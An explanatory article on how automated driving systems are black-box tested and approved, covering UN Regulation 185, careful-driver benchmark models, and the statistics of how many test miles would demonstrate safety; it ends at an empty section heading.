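# Black-box testing of self-driving cars as a safety standard, and how it compares with licensing human drivers

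## What black-box testing of a driving system is, and who requires it

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, or ADS, which is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Most of the evidence for deciding whether an ADS drives well enough to be used around the public comes from black-box testing, in which a tester puts the system into a chosen situation and judges it by its response, without using any knowledge of how it works inside. Engineers have long tested other products this way, but the method is unusually important for self-driving cars because their driving now depends on neural networks, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program.

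In a simple black-box test, a van stands at the kerb on a closed track, and the car under test comes down the lane at 40 km/h. When the car is 25 metres away, a dummy pedestrian slides out from behind the van and into its path. The tester records only when the car began to brake, how hard it braked, whether it swerved, and either the gap at which it stopped or the speed at which it hit the dummy. The car passes if it stops short of the dummy, whether the software classified the dummy as a person or a large dog, or slowed early because parked vans were often associated with hazards in its training data.

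Inspecting code or design can let a reviewer reason about situations that nobody has staged. For example, a reviewer of conventional code might find the rule that commands full braking whenever an object is in the car's path and less than two seconds away, and could then work through every situation in which that rule applies. A black-box test shows only what happened under the conditions tested, such as at 40 km/h with a particular dummy in particular light. Any claim about 45 km/h, rain, or a child pushing a bicycle is an extrapolation. But the test directly measures whether the car avoids hitting the pedestrian, and it can be run the same way for every manufacturer without access to trade secrets.

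Testers call a traffic situation described like this a scenario. It is a concrete scenario because every value is fixed. A logical scenario gives ranges instead (for example, the car travels at 20 to 60 km/h and the dummy appears 10 to 40 metres ahead), and testers draw as many concrete scenarios from it as they can run.

### The parts of a driving system

A conventional ADS divides the work among four parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the van test, perception must detect the dummy while most of it is still hidden, prediction must estimate that it will keep moving, planning must choose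 between braking and swerving, and control must brake or steer as hard as the tyres' grip allows.

Some of these parts, especially perception, are usually neural networks already, but engineers can inspect the data that passes between them. If the car hits the dummy, an engineer can use the log to tell whether perception failed to detect it or planning reacted too late.

An end-to-end network removes those handovers because it is a single neural network, trained to turn sensor data into a driving path or directly into steering and braking, with no separately specified modules in between. Japan's delegation to the UN group that writes the rules for automated driving discussed such systems in a paper of October 2026. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan says they respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, since they depend less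 on high-definition maps. But it is concerned about what it calls their "black-box nature", which makes it hard to see how the system reaches its outputs, reproduce its behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident.

Testing is still necessary even when a network's weights are fully disclosed. The weights are the numbers, often many millions of them, by which each unit multiplies the signals it receives before adding them up and passing on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. Anyone who has the weights and the layout of the network can compute exactly what it will output for a given camera image, but they can't read off a rule for how it behaves. No single weight stands for "pedestrian" or "brake", and the effect of each one depends on the others and on the image. To find out what the network does when a child in a grey coat steps out at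 dusk, a tester has to run it on an image of that scene, which is itself a test. Access to the weights makes such tests faster and cheaper, and may give partial clues about what the network responds to.

According to a paper on AI in vehicles before the same UN forum, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn while on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which must be validated and assessed again. An ADS that has passed the van test therefore has to pass it again if its maker retrains it. In October 2026, however, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through audits of how companies manage their data and models, partly so that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update.

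### Where the machine drives, and what happens when it cannot

Driver assistance differs from an ADS, though the two can look alike to a passenger. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and stays responsible. The UN covers these systems in a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). On the automation scale of the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5, an ADS begins at Level 3, where the human may look away but must take over when prompted. Testing the car alone cannot show whether driver assistance is safe, because the design relies on the human to catch the system's mistakes. With an ADS, the car's behaviour is the driver's behaviour, at least until the system hands control back.

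Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it to drive in. The ODD limits what the tests have to cover. A car that isn't designed to drive in snow needs no test of how it drives in snow, but it does need a test of whether it can detect that snow has started to fall.

A driving system's fallback is what it does when it cannot continue, usually a manoeuvre that stops the car where the risk is lowest. At Level 4, where no human stands by, China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, requires the car to switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or within its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is. At Level 3, the car performs a similar manoeuvre if the human fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published the standard on 30 July 2026, and it applies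 to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Three ways onto the road

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. No authority examines a vehicle before sale. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. None of them covers the driving itself. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

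In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the federal brake standard's requirement for a foot pedal in vehicles without manual controls, where a pedal makes little sense. The required stopping distances would not change. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the measurement would begin when the ADS transmits its braking command. The standard would thus check how quickly a car stops once its ADS has decided to brake. Whether the ADS decides to brake for the dummy behind the van would still be up to the manufacturer.

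In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme that would have gone further, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP. Under this voluntary scheme, companies would have reported and disclosed data in return for possible exemptions from the federal standards, and independent assessors would have judged safety. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to Crowell, the comments had persuaded the agency that participation would be "minimal". The carmakers' alliance expected the reporting burden to outweigh the benefit for most applicants, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the scheme made mandatory. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA also gave a second reason, that its newer deregulatory framework and expanded exemption programme served its aims better. Both reasons are believable, and the first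 shows a weakness of any voluntary test regime, which is that companies can choose not to be tested. The agency has since begun to update its guidance on ADS, with possible chapters on safety cases and testing methods, but that guidance is also voluntary, and the comment period runs to July 2027.

The European Union, Japan and others use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

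The third route is the operating permit, which a state or city grants to a company for a particular use of its cars. In California, the best-known case, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. More than one route can apply to the same car. A robotaxi in San Francisco, for example, has a manufacturer's certificate for its brakes and lights and a state permit for its driving. Type approval is not always enough on its own either. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the new UN rules do not by themselves admit driverless cars to public roads, and national approvals have to follow.

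### UN Regulation No. 185

Those new rules are the closest thing to a world standard for driving systems. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), wrote them in two versions with a shared technical core because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, and it serves as a template that each country may choose to turn into domestic law. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" will not do so.

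Both texts apply from Level 3 upward and require the manufacturer to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development through use on the road, and submit it to periodic internal and independent audits.

The system is then tested in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. The manufacturer must show that its simulators are credible enough for how it uses them, and the authority may demand demonstrations or further tests of its own. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the parked van, the manufacturer might first claim that the ADS avoids pedestrians who emerge from cover wherever a careful driver could. It would then explain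 why the chosen scenarios represent such encounters within the ODD, and attach the results from simulator, track and street. The authority reviews all of this. After release, the manufacturer must monitor how its cars perform and report safety-relevant events, and each car must store data about its automated driving.

The texts do contain requirements on behaviour, but these are general, such as the provision Sidley quotes that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The drafters deliberately left out most numbers. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

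Black-box testing is formally one part of the standard, but in practice it probably matters more than the co-chair's description suggests. An audit can establish that a company looks for hazards diligently, and a safety case can explain the reasoning behind a design, but there is little to support the claim that a neural network will make this car brake for that pedestrian except records of what the car did, in tests or on the road. The regulation does not specify how good those records must be. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run the state licensing offices, welcomed the preference for performance over prescription in its comments to NHTSA on the global text (AAMVA, 2026). That flexibility leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgement. Under the 1958 agreement, other countries rely on that judgement too, since a car approved by one country can go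 on sale in the others without further checks. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's demands on the competence of approval authorities also bind the countries that merely receive such approvals, the British delegate answered that they bind only the authority that grants the approval.

The forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, as news reports said at the time, but Regulation No. 185 has not yet been adopted under the 1958 agreement. More than half of that agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote and backed the regulation unanimously, while 13 countries voted for the sister text under the 1998 agreement (AFP in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The depositary notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them (13, on a count of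 62) object by 30 January 2027, the regulation will be treated as adopted and enter into force that day. In UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, entry into force was expected roughly a month after the vote, but the six-month period rules that out. When the regulation takes effect, it will not bind any party that has objected or given notice that it will not apply it from that date.

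The working groups have carried on as though the outcome were certain. A new workshop on putting the two texts into practice met on 15 October 2026. A guidance document is meant to tell manufacturers and authorities how to interpret the requirements and what evidence is sufficient. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum will consider it for adoption in March 2027, some weeks after the regulation should take effect. The United Kingdom has listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has asked the group to work out whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, first by identifying the problems, then by discussing possible rules, and only after that by amending the text.

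## How good a driver the machine must be

A test result means little without a pass mark. If the car in the van test hits the dummy at 10 km/h, someone has to decide whether a good driver would have stopped in time or no driver could have.

The simplest pass mark requires the ADS to have no more crashes per kilometre than human drivers average on the same roads. A system that only just meets this mark leaves the roads no more dangerous than before. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive person could take on extra risk by letting such a car drive. A stricter mark compares the machine only with drivers who are sober, alert and watching the road.

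The competent and careful driver of Regulation No. 185 is an even stricter standard, since a sober and attentive driver may still follow too closely or misjudge a merge. Testers can also apply this standard to a single staged scenario before release, by asking whether such a driver would have avoided the crash, whereas measuring a crash rate takes a great deal of driving.

Other standards concern the overall result. A positive risk balance means that automated driving does less total harm than human driving, even if only slightly. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition of licensing in 2017. A stricter standard would require a fixed margin, such as half the human crash rate, which leaves room for measurement error.

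"No unreasonable risk" may not be a separate standard. UNECE's UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without supervision. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The draft of the newer global rules required both freedom from unreasonable risk and the performance of a competent and careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If the older definition carries over, these two requirements are the same.

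In *Automated Vehicles* (2020), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, Britain's law reform bodies, considered a further test based on fault. Under this test, an ADS must not cause an accident for which a human driver would have been liable in negligence. The commissions described the choice of threshold as political rather than technical.

The possible standards can be far apart. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 200 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres, 50 of which injure pedestrians. Impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of the distance but have 80 of the crashes. The other drivers have 120 crashes in 95 million kilometres, or about 126 per 100 million. An ADS on the same streets has 140 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres, 65 of which injure pedestrians.

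This system has 30% fewer crashes than the average driver, so it passes the average-driver standard, exceeds a fixed margin of 20% and, if the injuries are equally severe, achieves a positive risk balance. It fails the standard of a sober and attentive driver. It also injures 30% more pedestrians, and if a careful driver would have avoided those extra crashes, it fails the competent and careful standard. People in cars get most of the benefit, while pedestrians, who never agreed to the exchange, are worse off.

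### Turning a careful driver into numbers

Regulation No. 157 contains the most detailed official attempt to define a competent and careful driver numerically. Its Annex 3 covers three motorway emergencies: another car cuts in, the car in front swerves away and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle (a cut-out), or the car in front brakes hard. For each concrete scenario, a computer simulates a careful driver. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario is "preventable" and the ADS should avoid the crash too. Annex 3 offers two such driver models as guidance and acknowledges that a machine may avoid some crashes that the simulated human cannot.

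In a cut-in, Performance model 1 works as follows:

1. The driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its own lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. Once the other car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
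4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

Performance model 2, also called the Fuzzy Safety Model, has no wandering zone in a cut-in. It predicts from the start of any sideways movement whether the two cars' paths will conflict, and compares the gap with distances it treats as safe and unsafe. The driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, gently at first (up to 4 m/s²) and harder if a crash is close (up to 6 m/s²). For a car at speed v behind one at speed u, one of its measures of an unsafe gap is

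d = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

where the terms are the distance covered before braking, the car's own braking distance, and the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose the car under test is doing 108 km/h (30 m/s) on a dry motorway and a car ahead in the next lane is doing 72 km/h (20 m/s), so the gap closes at 10 m/s. When the gap is 22 metres, the slower car begins to drift into the test car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.9 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and each starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide.

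Under model 1, the other car takes 0.375 seconds to leave its wandering zone, and the driver needs another 1.15 seconds to start braking. By then the gap has shrunk by 15.25 metres to 6.75 metres. The time to collision is about 0.7 seconds, so the driver brakes, but needs about 9.5 metres of gap to lose the 10 m/s closing speed at the model's braking rate. The cars collide at a closing speed of roughly 23 km/h, and the crash is classed as "not preventable".

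Under model 2, the driver notices the conflict as soon as the drift begins. The other car will close the 1.6 metres between their sides in 1.6 seconds, and the car under test needs 3.1 seconds to get completely past it. The formula gives an unsafe gap of 22.5 + 75 − 28.6, or about 69 metres, and only 22 are available. Braking starts after 0.75 seconds, with 14.5 metres left. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² would need 14.1 metres, and the model brakes harder than that as the gap shrinks, so it classes the same cut-in as "preventable".

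The main text of the regulation has a binding rule as well. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. (The other car must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.) With a closing speed v_rel of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. In this cut-in the time to collision is 1.1 seconds, so the system has no duty to avoid the crash. The verdicts change with the gap at which the drift begins:

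| Gap when the drift begins | Model 1 | Model 2 | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | Crashes | Avoids | No duty to avoid |
| 24 m | Crashes | Avoids | Must avoid |
| 26 m | Avoids | Avoids | Must avoid |

So the same regulation produces three different combinations of answers within four metres. The models also cover only a driver's response once the emergency has begun. A system that often drives into tight gaps could pass all of these comparisons and still have more emergencies than a careful person.

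### Testing the models against real drivers

For several years, nobody had published a check of these models against drivers in real emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) provided one for cut-ins, using recordings from SHRP2, an American study that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Several rounds of selection narrowed 685 cut-in events to 38 near-crashes in which an undistracted driver had braked and avoided the other car.

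The researchers reconstructed each event from the video, removed the human's braking, and kept the car at a constant speed until one of the models applied the brakes. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

Model 1 crashed in three of those 24, or 13%. It didn't brake at all in four of the 38 events, and none of those four led to a crash. In the other 34 it braked later than the human 27 times, and the median difference was half a second. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. People tend to react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model's delay is the same for a slow drift and a sudden swerve. Model 2 had no crashes and braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

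Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 seems to be neither competent nor careful and that model 2 may be overly careful. The finding about model 1 matters more for safety, since an ADS that only matched it could crash where ordinary drivers had not. But the comparison favours the humans, because the sample consisted of near-crashes and left out drivers who crashed in similar situations. Model 1's three crashes, against none for the humans, therefore don't show that it is worse than a typical driver. Its late braking is stronger evidence, particularly as the sample leaned towards younger drivers, who tend to notice hazards more slowly.

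Whether model 2 is too careful depends on what a careful driver is supposed to do. Mattas, Albano, Dona and colleagues (2022), who developed the model, argue in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that good drivers slow down gently in advance so that they never have to brake in an emergency. They compared four models on recorded traffic, judged their own the most suitable, and found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. However, the recordings were of everyday motorway driving, and Olleja and colleagues note that the model often reacted there to cars that never left their lane. A driver who brakes whenever a car in the next lane drifts slightly disrupts the traffic behind. Using such a driver as the benchmark would also make some crashes look preventable that a careful human could not have prevented.

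Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has developed a different reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This imaginary driver is never drunk or drowsy and never looks away, which no real person can keep up for long. According to Olleja and colleagues, it expects the other car to behave in a certain way and responds when evidence changes that belief. It therefore responds faster to a sudden swerve, which is strong evidence, than to a slow drift. Varying the response time in this way could correct the fixed delay of model 1.

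In 2022 Waymo published simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona. In the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's error, NIEON, Waymo's reference driver, avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's own system avoided 75%. NIEON is a demanding benchmark, and others can check the method because Waymo published it. But Waymo designed NIEON, chose how to fit it to data and ran the comparison with its own system, so an authority would want someone else to repeat the exercise before relying on it.

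### Who chooses the benchmark

Regulation No. 185 does not prescribe any of these models. On 31 May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers be asked in the accompanying guidance to explain how they determine and apply the competent and careful standard, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could use a reference driver or a "behaviour-based" approach, which presumably means describing how a careful driver behaves (the distance kept, the speed past parked vans) and showing that the ADS does the same. Under a revised proposal, also reported by GlobalAutoRegs, no single approach is presumed better and manufacturers may combine several.

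Britain's own law is similarly open to interpretation, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no driver model and no numerical threshold. The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer than they would otherwise be. It is sensible to require both, since the invented ADS above meets the second aim and could fail the first.

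There are good reasons for this freedom. Annex 3 covers three motorway emergencies and a driver who can only brake, so it is of little use for judging whether a robotaxi should pass a cyclist. Olleja and Bärgman's results also show the risk of writing a model into a rule before anyone has tested it on near-crashes. Seiniger, in a conference paper on type approval, adds that a few worst-case tests cannot verify the whole range of a programmable system's behaviour. An older safety device that passed the worst case would usually pass the easier ones, but software that copes at 60 km/h may fail at 45.

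The objection is that the manufacturer chooses the standard by which the authority will judge its product. In the invented city, a company with 140 crashes would pass if it chose to compare them with the figure of 200 for all drivers, but fail if it chose the figure of 126 for sober and attentive drivers. The company will often know its own results before it chooses. Two systems could then both be approved as "competent and careful" by standards that nobody can compare, and other countries would have to accept both approvals. The revised proposal calls for appropriate selection and processing of data on human drivers, but this helps only if the authority has the expertise to challenge the manufacturer's choices.

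Letting manufacturers choose their own method seems right while the models are this weak. An authority could still require each one to commit to its benchmark before the decisive tests and to show how that benchmark performs on real crashes and near-crashes.

### How much safer, and the cost of waiting

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents accepted the two equally only when the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

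This may be partly because people overrate their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found in three studies with 4,566 participants that this belief, together with a general distrust of algorithms, pushed safety demands to levels that may be unrealistic. People who think they drive much better than average see no benefit to themselves in a car that is only slightly better than average. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what people will accept once the cars are familiar.

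The best-known argument against requiring a high safety margin over human drivers comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term, when it could save hundreds of thousands more.

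The early gains are small. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save about 400 lives annually. The much larger totals come from decades of wider use and further improvement, so the argument is weaker if a series of shocking crashes turns the public against the technology, or if developers could improve their systems nearly as fast with small supervised fleets. An overall gain of 10% could also hide a rise in pedestrian injuries, as in the invented city. The policy also depends on an authority being able to tell a system that is 10% safer than human drivers from one that is 10% more dangerous, which takes an enormous amount of driving because deaths are rare.

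## How many miles would prove it

Driving 10 million miles in public without a death would be weak evidence that an ADS is safe. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers also cover that distance without a death about nine times in ten. A record without deaths is good evidence only if it is long enough that a worse driver would probably have had a fatal crash.

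### The zero-failure formula

Assume that deaths occur at a constant rate of r per mile and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below r, a tester needs a clean record so long that a system with a rate of exactly r would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

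n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. All the drivers in the United States together cover the same distance in about 50 minutes, which is why statisticians can measure the human death rate so well.

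If one person dies during the test, the tester must use the probability of at most one death, which is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn). This falls to 5% when rn reaches 4.74, so the test must cover about 435 million miles, which would take the same hundred cars almost 20 years. If two people die, the test must cover about 578 million miles.

The required mileage also depends on the human death rate, and a higher rate lowers it. At NHTSA's early estimate for 2024, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to about 250 million miles with no deaths or 395 million with one. The confidence level matters too. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough at the 2013 rate, but half of all systems exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass.

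Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would show a lower rate, and the hundred cars could drive them in about two months. Reported crashes occurred at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough. But many injuries and crashes go unreported, so these human rates are less certain than the death rate.

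A zero-failure test would also fail many good systems, so failing it doesn't show that a system is dangerous. An ADS exactly as safe as human drivers would pass the 275-million-mile test 5% of the time. One with half the human death rate would pass about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate about 74% of the time.

### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a system would have to drive before a tester could measure its death rate to within 20%. The random variation in a count of x events is roughly the square root of x, so precision depends on the number of events. At 95% confidence, the tester needs (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. A system about as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many.

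To show that a system is better than human drivers, the tester needs enough miles to separate its rate, λ, from the human rate, h. The formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − λ))²

where 1.645 limits the chance of passing a system that is no better than human drivers to 5%, and 0.842 gives a system that really has the rate λ an 80% chance of passing. For a system with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars more than 500 years. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the ADS about 43, but the count for the ADS varies so much by chance that it would fail the test half the time.

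| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

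Small improvements are the hardest to show because the formula divides by the square of the gap h − λ. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Groves favoured releasing cars early, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, which would take about 51 billion miles to justify by the same formula. Telling such a system apart from one that is 10% more dangerous than human drivers would take about 13 billion miles. An authority that adopted this policy would have to rely on crashes and injuries and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

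Fleets can now supply some of this evidence. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, too few to compare injuries or deaths usefully. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. That is enough to compare crashes, and also injuries if the difference is large, since a few tens of millions of miles could be enough to show that a system with half the human injury rate is better. For deaths, it is less than half the zero-failure minimum of 275 million miles, which is itself far below 11 billion.

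### An older result about software

Software engineers had met the same problem more than two decades earlier. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for flight-control software, their main concern, is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that the majority could outvote one that failed. But the benefit depends on how rarely the programs fail together, and establishing that takes the same infeasible amount of testing.

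Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an assessor knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, self-driving cars that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have roughly even odds of driving another 275 million without one.

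Cars are an easier case than aircraft. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, a target about 270 times less strict than the one for flight control. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would also cover 275 million miles in under two years, but with paying passengers on board. Collecting enough driving data to measure the death rate is therefore infeasible before release, and becomes feasible only when the public is already exposed to the risk.

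### Counting what the assessor already believes

The zero-failure formula ignores what an assessor already knows about the ADS from simulations, track tests and design reviews. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate, and updates it with the test results. This gives a probability that the system is safe enough, whereas classical 95% confidence means only that an unsafe system would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

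The prior is hard to choose because nobody can honestly give a probability to every possible death rate. When the test has produced few deaths or none, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor made up. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only one or two beliefs that evidence can support, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Engineers had already used CBI on nuclear protection systems when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars.

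In their main example, the developer aims for a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one, and the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the developer has succeeded. The least favourable prior puts that 90% on a system that only just meets the goal. It puts the other 10% on a system just worse than human drivers, because among unsafe systems that one is the most likely to produce a clean record. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the human rate, the miles needed for a 95% probability that the system is no worse than human drivers are

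n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

With θ at 0.9, this comes to 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million in the classical calculation. With θ at 0.1, it is 476 million. An assessor who thinks success and failure equally likely (θ at 0.5) needs about 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure. With θ at 0.95, the formula gives zero because the assessor already has the required confidence before any test driving.

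The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior, so an assessor has to justify being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety system that monitors the main one and can stop the car, and that is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They would base the prior on that verification and on the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks. This is reasonable for a car with such a monitor. For an end-to-end network without one, most of the prior would have to come from other black-box tests, and an assessor would find 90% much harder to defend.

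By the same theorem, a single death raises the requirement in the 90% example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. The assessor was optimistic only because they believed the system was extraordinarily safe, and a death is strong evidence against that belief. In the least favourable case, a system that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death suggests that this one did not. This is harsh on a developer who was merely unlucky, but a developer who claims credit for an exceptional design should expect to lose much of that credit when the design fails.

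### When the test miles differ from the future miles

Driving a car around to see how often it crashes randomly samples traffic situations, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025). The sample supports a claim about future crashes only if later driving has the same mix of situations.

A modest change in the mix of driving conditions can greatly raise the death rate. Suppose an ADS is 20 times as likely to cause a death on wet nights as in all other conditions. Wet nights make up 2% of its test miles but 10% of its miles after release, perhaps because the company has expanded to a rainier city. Its average death rate then more than doubles, although the car hasn't changed. Driving 275 million test miles without a death, which seemed to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, supports only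 a rate below 2.3 after release.

The human benchmark may also cover different driving from the car's. The national death rate includes deaths of motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, and deaths on fast rural roads where no robotaxi operates. A car that stays on city streets should have to beat the human rate on those streets, and if that rate is lower than the national one, the test has to cover more miles.

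The assumption that crashes are independent is also doubtful. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a new road layout could trigger a fault that causes several crashes in a week after years with none.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposed methods for reducing road testing. They found gaps in every one and concluded that none could fully replace driving in real traffic. They also report that a draft international specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggested about as much real-world test driving for a Level 3 system as for current Level 2 driver assistance, although the usual calculation gives a much larger and impractical figure for Level 3. The drafters seem to have chosen an amount that companies can afford, so most of the safety claim has to be justified by other evidence. Simulation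 offers faster ways to estimate rare failures, but their value depends on how well the simulator matches the road.

### When the software changes

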